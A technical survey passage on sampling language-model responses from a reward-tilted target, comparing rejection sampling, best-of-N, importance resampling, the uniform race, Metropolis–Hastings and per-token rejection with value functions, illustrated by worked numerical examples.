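The theorem requires N to be at least 4·log(2/ε) times the "universal coverage", the largest value that C takes for any target. It equals one over the probability of the base model's least likely response. In the three-response example it is 20, so about 240 draws are enough when ε = 0.1. For a language model that writes long texts, the required number of draws is far larger than any practical batch size, so the theorem can't explain how the method performs in practice.

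### How many draws are enough without a bound on the weights?

Block and Polyanskiy study the budget needed when the largest weight may be infinite. A rule sees n independent draws and must return one of them. They ask how large n must be for the output to come within ε of the target in TV, given only a limit on some divergence between the target and the base model. Their result covers every f-divergence, which is an average of the form

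D_f = E_{π_ref}[ f(w) ],

where f is convex, never negative, and has both value and slope zero at w = 1. The faster f grows, the more heavily the divergence counts large weights. A modified rejection sampler succeeds if n is at least 2 and

n ≥ [2/(1 − ε)] · log(2/ε) · (f′)⁻¹(4·D_f/ε).

Here (f′)⁻¹(u) is the weight at which the slope of f equals u. For KL, f(w) = w·log w − w + 1 has slope log w, so (f′)⁻¹(u) = eᵘ. The χ² divergence, which equals C − 1, uses f(w) = (w − 1)², whose slope 2(w − 1) is linear in the weight. The Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 is D_λ = log(E_{π_ref}[w^λ])/(λ − 1), and large weights influence it more as λ rises.

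| What is known to be bounded | Draws for a TV error of ε, apart from log factors |
|---|---|
| Largest weight C∞ | C∞ |
| Rényi divergence D_λ | exp(D_λ) · ε^(−1/(λ−1)) |
| χ² divergence | χ²/ε |
| KL divergence | exp(KL/ε), up to a constant in the exponent |
| Total variation | no number is enough |

At small errors, a KL divergence of 1 requires far more draws than a χ² divergence of 1. Ignoring constants, the χ² divergence requires about 10 draws for an error of 0.1 and 20 for an error of 0.05. For the KL divergence, halving the error squares the number of draws, so the same change raises it from exp(10), or about 22,000, to exp(20), or about 485 million.

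The proof uses a cap, but the sampler drops the heavy responses instead of clipping their weights. It aims at the target conditioned on w ≤ M. The TV between this distribution and the full target is the target probability of the dropped responses, which Block and Polyanskiy bound as follows:

1. Because f is convex, f(w)/w never falls as w increases beyond 1.
2. So for every response with a weight above M, w is at most f(w)·M/f(M).
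3. Averaging over those responses gives P(w > M) ≤ M·D_f/f(M), where P is the probability under the target.
4. For M ≥ 2, the area under the slope between M/2 and M shows that f(M) is at least (M/2)·f′(M/2), so P(w > M) ≤ 2·D_f/f′(M/2).

Setting M to twice (f′)⁻¹(4·D_f/ε) makes this probability at most ε/2. The remaining factors in n also keep the probability of failure below ε/2.

Clipping a response's weight at the cap causes less error than dropping the response. In the three-response example with a raw cap of 4, dropping C causes an error of 0.25, while clipping its weight causes an error of 0.107. Dropping makes the proof simpler and doesn't change how the number of draws grows.

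The proof also covers samplers that abstain. If log(1/δ) replaces log(2/ε) in the condition on n, the sampler accepts a response with probability at least 1 − δ, and the distribution of accepted responses is within ε of the target. An operator can therefore choose δ and ε separately.

Lower bounds show that no other selection rule could do much better in the worst case. No rule can return a response y from n draws with probability above n·π_ref(y), by the same counting argument as for exact methods. The output must therefore fall short of the target by at least E_n, the clipping excess at a cap equal to the number of draws. In the table of budgets and caps, the row for N = 2 allows up to three draws, counting the fallback. No rule with three draws can have an error below E_3 = 0.10, and the best of the three caps has an error of 0.147.

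To turn this into a bound for a given divergence, Block and Polyanskiy construct a single rare response with base probability ε/n and target probability 2ε. It appears among n draws with probability at most ε, so any rule returns it with probability at least ε below the target. The divergence between the two distributions stays within a limit Δ unless n is at least ½·(f′)⁻¹(Δ/2ε), which matches the upper bound up to constants and a logarithm. The rare response here changes with n, but under a mild condition on f they also construct one fixed pair of distributions that is nearly as hard for every large n. For KL divergence, the error on this pair falls no faster than about 1/log n.

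These are worst cases over all pairs with a given divergence, and a particular target can be much easier. For the random strings of 100 bits described earlier, the KL is 11.1, so at an error of 0.01 the KL formula gives exp(1,110) draws, a number with more than 480 digits. But the log weights of strings drawn from the target cluster around 11.1 with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Only about 1% of the target has weights above a cap of roughly a billion, so a few billion draws are enough for an error of that order. This is still impractical, but far fewer than the 3 × 10^16 draws that an exact sample takes on average. The KL formula gives such a large number because a KL limit alone allows a small share of the target to have enormous weights.

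A limit on TV rules out even less. Suppose the target copies the base model 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time returns a response the base model never produces. A single base draw is within 0.01 of this target in TV, and even the best way of choosing among a million draws gets no closer. Block and Polyanskiy prove the same obstacle exists for every f whose slope is bounded. Even if a language model gives every response some probability, the practical result is the same when that probability is too small for the response to appear within any realistic budget.

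### Estimating the normaliser with pilot draws

The rules for choosing a cap refer to the weight w, but the sampler only sees the raw weight. An operator who wants the cap to match the budget can therefore estimate Z first:

1. Draw K pilot responses from the base model and average their raw weights to get an estimate Ẑ.
2. Choose the cap M for the budget N, and set the raw cap to ẐM.
3. Run the capped sampler on up to N new draws.

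An error in Ẑ only changes the cap, from M to MẐ/Z, so the accepted responses are exact samples from a slightly different clipped distribution. Suppose that in the three-response example the operator wants a raw cap of 4, but the 20 pilot draws miss C. The estimate of Z then averages about 1.26 instead of 1.6, which lowers the raw cap to 3.2 and raises the TV among accepted responses from 0.107 to 0.134.

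A rough estimate of Z is therefore enough, and the average coverage determines how many draws it takes. The relative standard deviation of Ẑ is √((C − 1)/K). By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that Ẑ is off by more than half is at most 4(C − 1)/K, which is under 4% for 100 pilot draws in the example. In general, the pilot needs some fixed multiple of C draws, whereas the main run needs on the order of C/ε draws when C is all that the operator knows. The pilot therefore takes fewer draws than the main run if the required error is small. It can take more when the operator wants only one rough sample, because the fixed multiple may be in the hundreds. One pilot is enough for many samples from the same prompt.

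The normaliser matters more for the target that Huang and colleagues use, with weights max(r(y) − λ, 0)/β, because an error in the normaliser λ changes which responses the sampler can accept. In their experiments, they used the same N draws to estimate λ and to run the rejection sampler, which avoids a separate pilot run. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled batches of N from that pool. In a comparison with N = 8,192, the sampler accepted a response within N draws for every prompt, model, reward model and value of β tested. Since the weights of this target are at most 1 + R_max/β, failures would be common only if R_max/β were in the thousands.

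Reusing the draws makes the estimate of Z depend on the response being tested. With an exponential tilt and a single draw, the estimate is that draw's own raw weight. The draw's estimated weight is therefore 1 whatever its reward, and the accepted responses follow the base model. With N draws, no estimated weight can exceed N. The effect should be small for thousands of draws, unless a few responses account for most of the average.

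### Limits on tokens or time

A limit on tokens or clock time, unlike a limit on the number of draws, biases the accepted responses towards short ones by an amount we can calculate.

Suppose that the sampler runs one draw at a time and must stop after L tokens in total. Let a be the acceptance rate, ℓ(y) the length of y, and R_k the total length of k rejected draws. If the sampler accepts y after k rejections, it can return y only if R_k + ℓ(y) is at most L. Summing over k gives

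P(return y) = a · π*(y) · G(L − ℓ(y)), with G(s) = Σ_{k≥0} (1 − a)^k · P(R_k ≤ s).

G never falls as s grows, so a shorter response has at least as large a factor as a longer one.

Suppose a base model writes a response of 100 tokens half the time and one of 300 tokens the other half. Both have the same reward, so the target also gives each a probability of one half. The sampler accepts only one draw in five because its bound is loose. Without a limit on draws, it generates an average of 1,000 tokens per accepted response.

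| Token limit | Runs that return an answer | Short responses among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14% | 100% |
| 300 | 26% | 61% |
| 600 | 46% | 56% |
| 1,200 | 72% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 88% | 51% |

The bias shrinks as more runs finish. If a share S of runs returns an answer in time, the total variation distance (TV) between those answers and the target is at most 1 − S, because an unlimited run would give the same answers in those cases and could differ only in the remaining runs. In this example the bias is much smaller than this bound, except at 200 tokens, where the long response never fits.

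The sampler can remove this length bias by starting no new draws once it reaches the limit, but finishing the draw in progress and returning it if it passes. Whether a draw starts then depends only on the lengths of earlier, rejected draws, so its own length doesn't affect whether it counts. Every response's probability is scaled by the same factor, and the returned responses follow π* exactly. However, a run can exceed the limit by up to one response.

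If each response also has a token limit and the sampler rejects every response that is cut off, its answers follow π* conditioned on fitting within that limit. The sampler never returns longer responses, however many draws it is allowed.

### An experiment with a limit of 50 attempts

The choice of fallback can determine whether a sampler's guarantees hold, as Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*. They aim to limit how often a language model's output contains a false claim. A second model rates its confidence in each claim, and the sampler accepts a response if the product of these ratings reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known errors to guarantee an average error rate on new prompts, even if the confidence ratings are poor.

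Some prompts may have no response that passes a strict threshold. To deal with them, the researchers mix an abstention into the base distribution. Each attempt produces an abstention with a fixed probability b, called the abstention mass, and an abstention always passes and always counts as correct. If a response from the language model passes with probability p, an unlimited run abstains with probability

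b / [b + (1 − b)·p].

In the main experiments b is 0.1. A run then abstains 18% of the time if half the model's responses pass, and 92% of the time if one in a hundred passes.

One test used biographies written by the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with confidence ratings from GPT-4o. The researchers estimated the threshold from 20 responses per prompt and then ran the sampler with a limit of 50 attempts. For runs still unfinished at the limit, they tried a pessimistic fallback, which counts the run as a false response with a perfect confidence rating, and an optimistic one, which abstains.

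With b at 0.1 or 0.2, the observed error rates met their targets even under the pessimistic fallback. As b approached zero, more runs reached the limit, and the guarantee failed under that fallback when the target was strict. With abstention as the fallback, the observed error rates met their targets at every b tested.

The failure formula explains most of this pattern. Since an abstention always passes, the probability that all 50 attempts fail is at most (1 − b)^50. For b = 0.1 this bound is 0.5%, too small for the fallback to matter much. For b = 0.01 the probability reaches 61% on prompts where the model's own responses never pass. A smaller b also led to a higher threshold in the calibration step, so each of the model's responses is less likely to pass and more runs reach the limit.

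Emmenegger and colleagues use the two fallbacks as rough limits on what an unlimited run would do. For a single prompt, a more precise estimate is possible. The number of trials is independent of the output, so the unfinished runs would have ended in the same proportions as the finished ones. If b is 0.01 and the model's responses pass once in 1,000 attempts, 91% of the unfinished runs would eventually have abstained, and the optimistic fallback is close to the result of an unlimited run. If b is 0.001 and one response in 100 passes, only 9% would have abstained. The optimistic fallback then replaces many responses that would have passed, some of them containing false claims, with abstentions that count as correct.

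An error guarantee that counts abstentions as correct also does little to limit the error rate among the answers themselves. A sampler that abstains half the time and is right in 60% of its answers meets a target of 80% correct. On the biographies, the share of actual answers without any false claim was slightly lower than for a competing method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished text.

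The abstentions also reduced usefulness. A language model used to judge the biographies rated heavily edited texts above refusals, so the competing method scored higher on average over all prompts. When the sampler did answer, its biographies lost less quality than the competing method's as the factuality target rose. On mathematics problems, where deleting a step can ruin a solution, the sampler's answers became more likely to be complete and correct as the target rose, while the competing method left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above.

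## Which selection rule makes the best use of N draws?

The samplers in the previous section test draws one at a time and return the first that passes. If an operator generates all N responses in a batch anyway, a rule can compare the whole batch before returning one of them. Three such rules need no cap and no fallback:

- Best-of-N returns the response with the highest reward.
- Importance resampling picks a response at random, with probability proportional to its raw weight exp(r/β). Papers on language models call it soft best-of-N.
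- The uniform race divides each raw weight by its own random number between 0 and 1 and returns the response with the largest result.

The table gives the TV between each rule's output and π* in the three-response example.

| Draws N | Best-of-N | Importance resampling | Uniform race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.293 | 0.106 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.065 | 0.027 |
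| 20 | 0.437 | 0.036 | 0.003 |

### Best-of-N

The output of best-of-N depends on the order of the rewards, not on their size. Let F(y) be the probability that a base draw has a reward of at most r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. If no two responses tie, best-of-N returns y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

In the example, best-of-N returns A with probability 0.7^N and C with probability 1 − 0.95^N. Best-of-10 returns A 3% of the time, B 57% and C 40%, while the target probabilities are 44%, 31% and 25%. As N grows, the probability of returning C approaches 1, and the TV distance from π* approaches 0.75.

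Best-of-2 has the smallest error in its row because two draws rarely include C. Any rule that returns one of two draws returns C at most 9.75% of the time, so its TV is at least 0.25 − 0.0975 = 0.1525. Best-of-2 attains this minimum by returning C whenever either draw is C. With more draws, always returning C when it appears produces too many Cs and too few As.

The temperature β doesn't appear in the formula, so best-of-N can't target a particular tilt of the reward. If each individual response is very unlikely, best-of-N gives a response whose reward is at quantile u of the base model's rewards a weight of N·u^(N−1). Since u^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1)·log u), this is an exponential tilt with log u as the reward, rather than the original reward, and a temperature of 1/(N − 1).

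The KL of best-of-N from the base model is then log N − 1 + 1/N. Aminian and colleagues cite earlier proofs that this expression is an upper bound in general. For N = 10 it is 1.40, and the actual KL in the example is 1.22. On the objective J with β = 1, best-of-10 scores 0.01, compared with 0.28 for the base model and 0.47 for π*. Its average reward is much higher than the base model's, but the KL penalty cancels almost all of that reward.

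*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a similar example with three responses, in which best-of-N stays well below the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL until N is about 50. By then it almost always returns the highest-reward response, which is the extreme end of that tradeoff.

### Importance resampling

Importance resampling uses β and approaches π* as N grows. Write v for the raw weight of a response. The output probability of y is

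π_ref(y) · v(y) · E[ N / (v(y) + v(Y_2) + … + v(Y_N)) ],

where the other N − 1 responses are base draws. For large N, the average raw weight of the batch is close to Z, and the formula approaches π_ref(y)·v(y)/Z, which is the target. If β goes to zero with N fixed, the rule becomes best-of-N. If β grows without limit, it picks uniformly from the batch and its output follows the base model.

With a finite batch, the rule returns high-weight responses too rarely, because a high-weight response raises the total weight of its own batch. In a batch of one C and nine As, the total is 17, so the rule picks C 47% of the time. If the total always equaled its average of 16, the rule would pick C half the time.

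The soft best-of-n paper bounds the resulting error by replacing the average of the reciprocal with the reciprocal of the average, which is never larger. The output probability is therefore at least N/(w(y) + N − 1) times π*(y), and averaging the logarithm under the target gives

KL(π*‖output) ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)/N),

where C is the average coverage. For N = 10 in the example, the bound is 0.087 and the actual KL is 0.013.

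For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also bounds the KL by sinh²(1/(2β))/N, which can be computed without knowing C. With 1,000 draws, this guarantees a KL of at most 0.01 if β is at least 0.27. At β = 0.05, guaranteeing a KL of at most 1 takes 121 million draws.

The paper also claims that the TV can't fall faster than 1/√N. That conflicts with a proof by Shin and colleagues, who find that for bounded positive weights the error is

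TV ≈ (1/2N) · E_{π*}| w − C |,

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/N. In the example this is 0.77/N, which agrees with the table for large N. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 75 draws, compared with 15 for the uniform race.

### The uniform race

The uniform race works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and compute their raw weights v_1, …, v_N.
2. Draw an independent number U_i between 0 and 1 for each response.
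3. Give each response the score v_i/U_i.
4. Return the response with the largest score.

The race doesn't need Z, because dividing every raw weight by Z would leave the order of the scores unchanged. Shin and colleagues point out that the rule is a special case of priority sampling, a 2007 technique for estimating sums over large collections of weighted items. They study how close the winner's distribution is to π*.

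In a batch of two responses with raw weights a < b, for example, importance resampling picks the lighter one with probability a/(a + b), whereas the race picks it with probability a/(2b).

| Batch | Importance resampling returns the lighter | Uniform race returns the lighter |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A and C | 1/9 | 1/16 |
| B and C | 1/5 | 1/8 |

The race leans further towards the heavier response, which partly makes up for the batches that don't contain it.

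On a log scale, all three rules return the draw with the highest total of r/β and a noise term, which is zero for best-of-N. In the race, the log of the score is r/β − log U, where −log U is an exponential random number with mean 1. Importance resampling instead adds noise from the Gumbel distribution, an equivalence that Aminian and colleagues use to motivate the rule.

### Every cap at once

A draw passes the test at raw cap K exactly when its score, v/U, is at least K, as in the batch version of quasi-rejection sampling. The scores therefore determine which draws pass at every possible cap, and the race's winner is the draw that would pass at the highest cap.

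This connection also gives the distribution of the winner. We now divide the scores by Z, so that they use the weight w. Given a response y, the score w(y)/U is always above w(y) and has density w(y)/s² at each s above it. Multiplying by π_ref(y) gives

π*(y)/s² for s > w(y).

A draw y with score s wins if the other N − 1 scores are all below s, and the probability of this depends on s but not on y. Given a winning score s, the output therefore follows π* restricted to responses with weights below s. If s is above the largest weight C∞, the restriction excludes no responses, so the output is an exact sample from π*.

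In the example, each draw has a raw score above 8 with probability 0.2, so 89% of runs with ten draws include at least one such score. In those runs, the winner follows π* exactly. In the other 11%, the winner is always A or B. The race therefore returns C with probability 0.25·(1 − 0.8^N), and its TV from the target is 0.25·0.8^N for two or more draws.

Shin and colleagues also prove a bound that holds when the largest weight is unknown or enormous:

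TV ≤ inf over M > 0 of { E_M + [1 − (1 − E_M)/M]^N }.

As in the previous section, the first term covers clipping and the second is the probability that a rejection sampler with cap M rejects all N draws. The proof compares the two methods on the same draws and the same random numbers:

1. If no score reaches M, the error is at most 1, whichever response the race returns.
2. If some scores reach M, the rejection sampler returns the first such draw. Clipping has made responses heavier than M too rare in its output.
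3. The race returns the draw with the largest score instead, which makes these heavy responses more common.
4. The race doesn't overcorrect, because the ratio of its output probability to π* never rises with the weight. Its error in these runs is therefore no larger than the rejection sampler's.

The cap appears only in the proof, so the bound holds for the best cap without anyone having to choose it. This matters for response D, where the choice of cap made a large difference. With 100 draws, the race's error is at most 0.0006, the same bound as for the well-chosen cap in the previous section, but running the race requires no knowledge of D.

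If only the average coverage is finite, the error is at most 2C/(eN), where e is about 2.718. With D included, 1,000 draws guarantee an error below 0.002, whereas the capped sampler's guarantee in the previous section was just under 0.01.

### The best possible worst case

Setting M to C∞ in the theorem makes the clipping excess zero and leaves

TV ≤ (1 − 1/C∞)^N.

No rule that returns one of its N draws has a better guarantee than truncated rejection sampling over all targets with the same largest weight C∞. Suppose that almost all of the target's probability is on one response, which the base model produces with probability 1/C∞. With probability (1 − 1/C∞)^N, none of the N draws is that response, so no rule can return it, even one designed with full knowledge of the target.

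If rewards are pass/fail and the base model passes with probability p, then C∞ is 1/p, and every rule that returns a random passing response when there is one has an error of exactly (1 − p)^N. The uniform race, importance resampling and best-of-N with random tie-breaking are all the same rule in this case, so the choice between them matters only for graded rewards.

Other rules can do better than the race on particular targets, despite its worst-case guarantee, as best-of-2 showed. In the example, C appears in 26.5% of six-draw batches. A rule could match the target exactly by returning C in 94% of those batches, for the required total of 25%, and adjusting its choices between A and B. The race with six draws has an error of 0.066. But constructing the exact rule requires the target probabilities, which are unknown for a real language model.

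Shin and colleagues prove that, among rules that use only the relative weights in the batch and ignore the order of the draws, the race is the only one with this worst-case guarantee, even up to a constant factor for each N. To see why, suppose N = 2 and there are two possible responses, with raw weights 1 and 2. If the base model produces the lighter response with a small probability η, its target probability is about η/2. About 2η of the batches contain both responses, so a rule that picks the lighter one from a mixed batch with probability q returns it about 2qη of the time. Here 1 − 1/C∞ is η/2, so with two draws the guarantee only allows an error of order η². The rule must therefore match the target to first order in η, which requires q = 1/4. The race uses this probability, while importance resampling uses 1/3.

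### Comparisons at the same budget

For every target, base model and N, the race's TV is no larger than importance resampling's. Shin and colleagues prove the same ordering for KL in both directions and for all other f-divergences.

The race with n + 1 draws is also at least as accurate as a rejection sampler with 2n + 1 draws that uses n for a pilot estimate of Z, n for testing and one as a fallback. This holds however the operator sets the cap before the pilot.

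The gap can be large even for an easy target. Suppose there are two responses, each with base probability 1/2, and their target probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. With 11 draws, the race has an error of 0.000004, the pilot-based sampler has an error of at least 0.0026 at any setting, and importance resampling has an error of about 0.018. Comparing such small errors exaggerates the practical difference between the race and a well-tuned pilot-based sampler, because both need a number of draws proportional to log(1/error). The pilot multiplies that number by a constant factor, whereas importance resampling needs a number of draws proportional to 1/error.

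In the three-response example, the race with three draws has an error of 0.128, compared with 0.147 for the best of the three caps in the previous section.

### Equivalence with Metropolis–Hastings

The race has the same output distribution as independent Metropolis–Hastings, a much older sequential method. This method starts with the first base draw as its current response and switches to each new draw with probability min(1, v_new/v_current). After N draws, it returns the current response.

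If the batch is A and then B, the method always switches to B. If it is B and then A, the method switches to A half the time. Both orders are equally likely, so the method returns A from a batch containing one of each with probability 1/4, the same as the race. Shin and colleagues prove that the output distributions agree for every fixed N. The two methods can still return different responses on a particular run. Their output distributions may also differ if the operator decides when to stop by looking at the draws.

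The race is easier to run in parallel. Several machines can each run a race on their own draws, and the overall winner is the one with the largest score among the machines' winners. An operator can also add draws later by keeping only the current winner and its score, but the total number of draws must not depend on the scores.

Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove that Metropolis–Hastings has the same advantage over importance resampling. They combine several models, each trained for a different reward, by multiplying their next-token probabilities and rescaling at each token. The resulting texts don't quite follow the product of the models' whole-response probabilities, and the rescaling factors give the weights that correct for this. Their proof doesn't depend on how the draws are produced, so it also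 covers reward-tilted targets.

The tests used small artificial models whose output distributions could be calculated. With nine draws, Metropolis–Hastings had a lower average KL than importance resampling in all five settings. In three of them, its average KL was still lower when importance resampling had 51 draws. Returning the draw with the largest weight, as best-of-N does, could be worse than not correcting at all.

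They also show how to estimate a guaranteed improvement from the raw weights alone. Compared with a single base draw, the method raises J by at least β times the average of

log(mean of the raw weights) − mean of the log raw weights

over batches of N. For N = 2 and β = 1 in the example, the guaranteed gain is 0.059 and the actual gain is 0.103. The same guarantee holds for importance resampling. It doesn't tell the operator how far the output still is from π*. Kurennoy and colleagues also prove that each additional draw raises J by no more than the one before it.

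### Long responses

For long responses, the choice of rule can matter much less than the number of draws. Kurennoy and colleagues study targets whose log weights spread out as responses get longer, and let the number of draws grow to match. In the limit, the smallest TV any rule can achieve is the target probability of responses with weights above N. These responses are too rare under the base model to appear reliably in the batch. Both importance resampling and Metropolis–Hastings reach this minimum.

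In the earlier example of random 100-bit strings, 66,000 draws (the exponential of the KL) leave an error of roughly one half with either rule. With 1,000 draws, the error is over 0.8.

### Tests on mathematics problems

Shin and colleagues compared the rules on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-level problems. For each problem they tested, they generated a fixed pool of 4,096 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, at a sampling temperature of 0.3. An OpenAssistant reward model scored the responses. In every trial, each rule selected one of N responses drawn at random from the pool.

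Because the pool was fixed, the researchers could treat it as the base model, tilt it by exp(r/β), and calculate Z and every target probability. They estimated each method's output distribution by repeating the selection a million times for their main example (one GSM8K problem at β = 0.15 and β = 0.85) and 100,000 times in the other tests.

On the main example, the race had a lower TV than importance resampling and the pilot-based sampler at both temperatures. The pilot-based sampler had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers chose its setting afterwards to give the best result at each N. The race was about as accurate as a rejection sampler given the largest weight in the pool. Tests on eight problems from each benchmark, and over a range of β on selected problems, showed the same pattern. On some problems, all the methods were so close to the target after a few draws that the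 experiment could not distinguish them.

Part of this limit comes from the number of trials, because even an exact sampler's observed frequencies differ from the target by chance. If 4,096 different responses were equally likely, a TV estimate from 100,000 exact samples would be about 0.08, and one from a million samples about 0.025. Shin and colleagues ran an exact sampler alongside the others to show how large this chance error was.

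The share of correct answers was a poorer guide than TV. At β = 0.15, the race, importance resampling and the pilot-based sampler all came close to the target's accuracy with enough draws, although their TVs still differed visibly. At β = 0.85, accuracy followed TV more closely. Correctness is a single event, so the difference in accuracy can't exceed the TV but can be far smaller. If B is the only correct answer in the three-response example, importance resampling with two draws is correct 30.1% of the time and the target 31.3%, yet the TV is 0.177.

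The pool also makes the task easier by limiting the weights. Each of its 4,096 responses has a pool probability of at least 1/4,096, so no weight can exceed 4,096. The full model may have high-reward responses that are much rarer than this, and the pool probably contains none of them. The experiments therefore compare the rules well when the batch can cover the target, but they don't show how close any rule would come to the full model's tilted distribution.

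### "Rejection sampling" in model training

In language-model training, "rejection sampling" usually has a looser meaning. Developers generate several responses to each prompt, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune the language model on the top ones, as Lambert describes in *Rejection Sampling*. The name comes from the statistical method, with the reward model as the filter. Lambert calls this practice one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, with no standard implementation.

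This procedure has no acceptance probability and no β. If developers keep the best response to each prompt, the training data follow the best-of-N distribution, not π*. In the three-response example with ten draws, 57% of the training responses would be B and 3% would be A. Repeating the procedure strengthens the selection. If the model learned the best-of-10 distribution perfectly, the best of ten new draws would have the same distribution as the best of 100 original draws, and it would be C 99.4% of the time.

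Developers can also rank the responses to all prompts together and keep those with the highest rewards. This changes the mix of prompts as well. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, the five highest-reward responses include two to one prompt and none to another.

With pass/fail rewards, keeping every response that passes is exact rejection sampling for each prompt. Prompts with high pass rates contribute more of the training data unless developers keep the same number of responses from each prompt. With graded rewards, developers who want training data close to π* could keep the winner of a uniform race instead of the top-scoring response. This requires no extra draws.

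## Can a response be rejected before it is finished?

The samplers described so far generate complete responses and then discard most of them. To reject earlier, a sampler can test each token or block of tokens and replace only the piece that fails, or it can abandon a whole draft partway through and start a new one.

### Rejection at every step

Suppose first that the sampler can compute the value function V, the expected final score of a partial response. It then builds the response one token at a time:

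1. Draw a next token from the base model, given the text so far.
2. Accept it with probability V(text including the new token)/B, where B is at least as large as the value after any possible next token. After a rejection, draw another token for the same position.
3. Move on to the next position, and never return to an earlier one.

The proof for whole responses also applies at each position. The accepted token is distributed in proportion to π_ref times V, which is exactly its distribution under π*. The finished response is therefore an exact sample from π*.

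The number of token draws depends on the per-step weight, which is a token's probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model, given the same prefix. This ratio equals V after the token divided by V before it. With the smallest valid B, the mean number of draws at a position is the largest per-step weight there. If no per-step weight exceeds C_act, a response of H tokens takes at most C_act·H token draws on average.

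Because the weight of a whole response is the product of its per-step weights, rejecting at every step can take far fewer draws than rejecting whole responses. Suppose the base model writes H random bits and only the string of all ones passes. The target always writes a 1, which the base model does half the time, so every per-step weight is at most 2, while the passing string has a weight of 2^H. For 20 bits, rejection at every step takes 40 single-bit draws on average, compared with about a million complete strings for whole-response rejection.

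The same method works with blocks of tokens, and treating the whole response as one block gives ordinary rejection sampling. In the earlier example of 100 random bits tilted towards ones, testing every bit requires generating about 146 bits. Testing blocks of ten requires about 4,500, because the largest weight of a block is 45.

In the three-response example, A and C begin with the same token, and we now assume that all three responses are two tokens long. Rejection at every step takes 5.3 token draws on average, compared with 10 for whole-response rejection. The largest per-step weight is 5.45, for C after the shared token, which is above C's whole-response weight of 5. The largest per-step weight can therefore exceed the largest whole-response weight, although Rohatgi and colleagues state that it never does. This happens because the target makes the shared token slightly less likely than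 the base model does, so the weight of C's second token must be above 5 for the two per-step weights to multiply to 5.

The average cost still can't be worse than for whole responses if the sampler uses the tightest bound after each prefix. The mean number of draws at position h is

Σ_prefix π*(prefix) · (largest per-step weight after it) = Σ_prefix π_ref(prefix) · (largest weight of the prefix plus one token).

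The weight of a partial response is an average over its completions, so it can't exceed C∞. Each position therefore takes at most C∞ draws on average, and the whole response at most C∞·H tokens, the same as ordinary rejection sampling. This guarantee no longer holds if the sampler uses a single bound for all prefixes, because every position then takes as many draws as the worst prefix would.

### What errors in the value function do

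In practice the sampler has to use an estimate V̂, typically obtained by completing many partial responses with the base model and fitting a network to the final scores. Suppose the estimate for the shared token in the three-response example comes from 20 completions. With probability 25%, none of them is C, and the estimate is 1 instead of 1.47. The sampler then returns B 40% of the time instead of 31%, even if it uses the exact score for the second token.

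On long responses, such errors can accumulate. If the final scores are exact, the per-step sampler's output distribution π̂ satisfies

π̂(y)/π*(y) = constant · Π_h [ V̂(y_1…y_h) / average of V̂ one token later ],

where h runs from 1 to H − 1 and the average is over the base model's next token. Every factor is 1 if V̂ is consistent, meaning that the value of each prefix equals the average value of its extensions. A consistent estimate is the exact value function of some score, possibly the wrong one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the sampling error then doesn't grow with length. An ordinary network trained by regression has no reason to be consistent.

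Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of the damage. In the first, the base model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a string passes if it contains no c. The target is therefore a uniform random string of a's and b's. The estimate V̂ is too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the latest letter is a, and correct otherwise. The per-step sampler then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or about 1/2 + ε/4.

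This hardly matters for one letter. But over the whole string, the expected number of a's rises by about εH/4, while the standard deviation of the count is only √H/2. The shift is about ε√H/2 standard deviations, so the TV distance grows in proportion to ε√H until it approaches 1. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.02 for one letter, 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

The second example uses the random bits tilted towards ones. Here V̂ is the true value function delayed by one token, so it gives each prefix the true value of that prefix without its last bit. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it is the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1. The sampler therefore picks each bit half the time, and its output follows the base model's distribution, without the tilt. If the reward is the fraction of ones and β = 1/H, the objective J falls from 0.62 to 0.50,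 whatever the length.

The delayed estimate shows whether the last bit was a good choice, but one step too late to change it unless the sampler can go back.

### A sampler that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, is a random walk over partial responses. At each step the walk stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it deletes the last token or adds a new one, with probabilities proportional to these quantities:

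- V̂(current text) for deleting the last token;
- π_ref(token | current text) · V̂(text including the token) for adding a particular token.

An empty text has nothing to delete, and a complete response can only lose its last token.

With the delayed estimate, the per-step sampler treats 0 and 1 alike, but the walk is more likely to delete a 0. When the walk moves from a partial string, it deletes the last bit with probability 65% if that bit is 0 and 41% if it is 1.

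If the program uses the exact score for complete responses, the walk visits them in the proportions of π* in the long run, even if V̂ is wrong for partial ones. We can assign each link between a text and the same text plus one token the strength π_ref(longer text)·V̂(longer text). From any text, the walk chooses among the adjoining links in proportion to their strengths, so its long-run share of time at each text is proportional to the total strength of that text's links. A complete response y has only one link, and its strength is π_ref(y) times the exact score of y, which is proportional to π*(y).

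The estimates for partial responses affect only the speed. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V everywhere, then after about H²·(1 + ε)⁴·log(1/δ) steps, ignoring further log factors, the walk is at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). The distribution of those complete responses is within δ of π* in TV. Since most runs end on a partial response, the program has to repeat the walk on the order of H times, which takes about H³ steps in total. A modified walk that stays longer at complete responses reduces this to about H².

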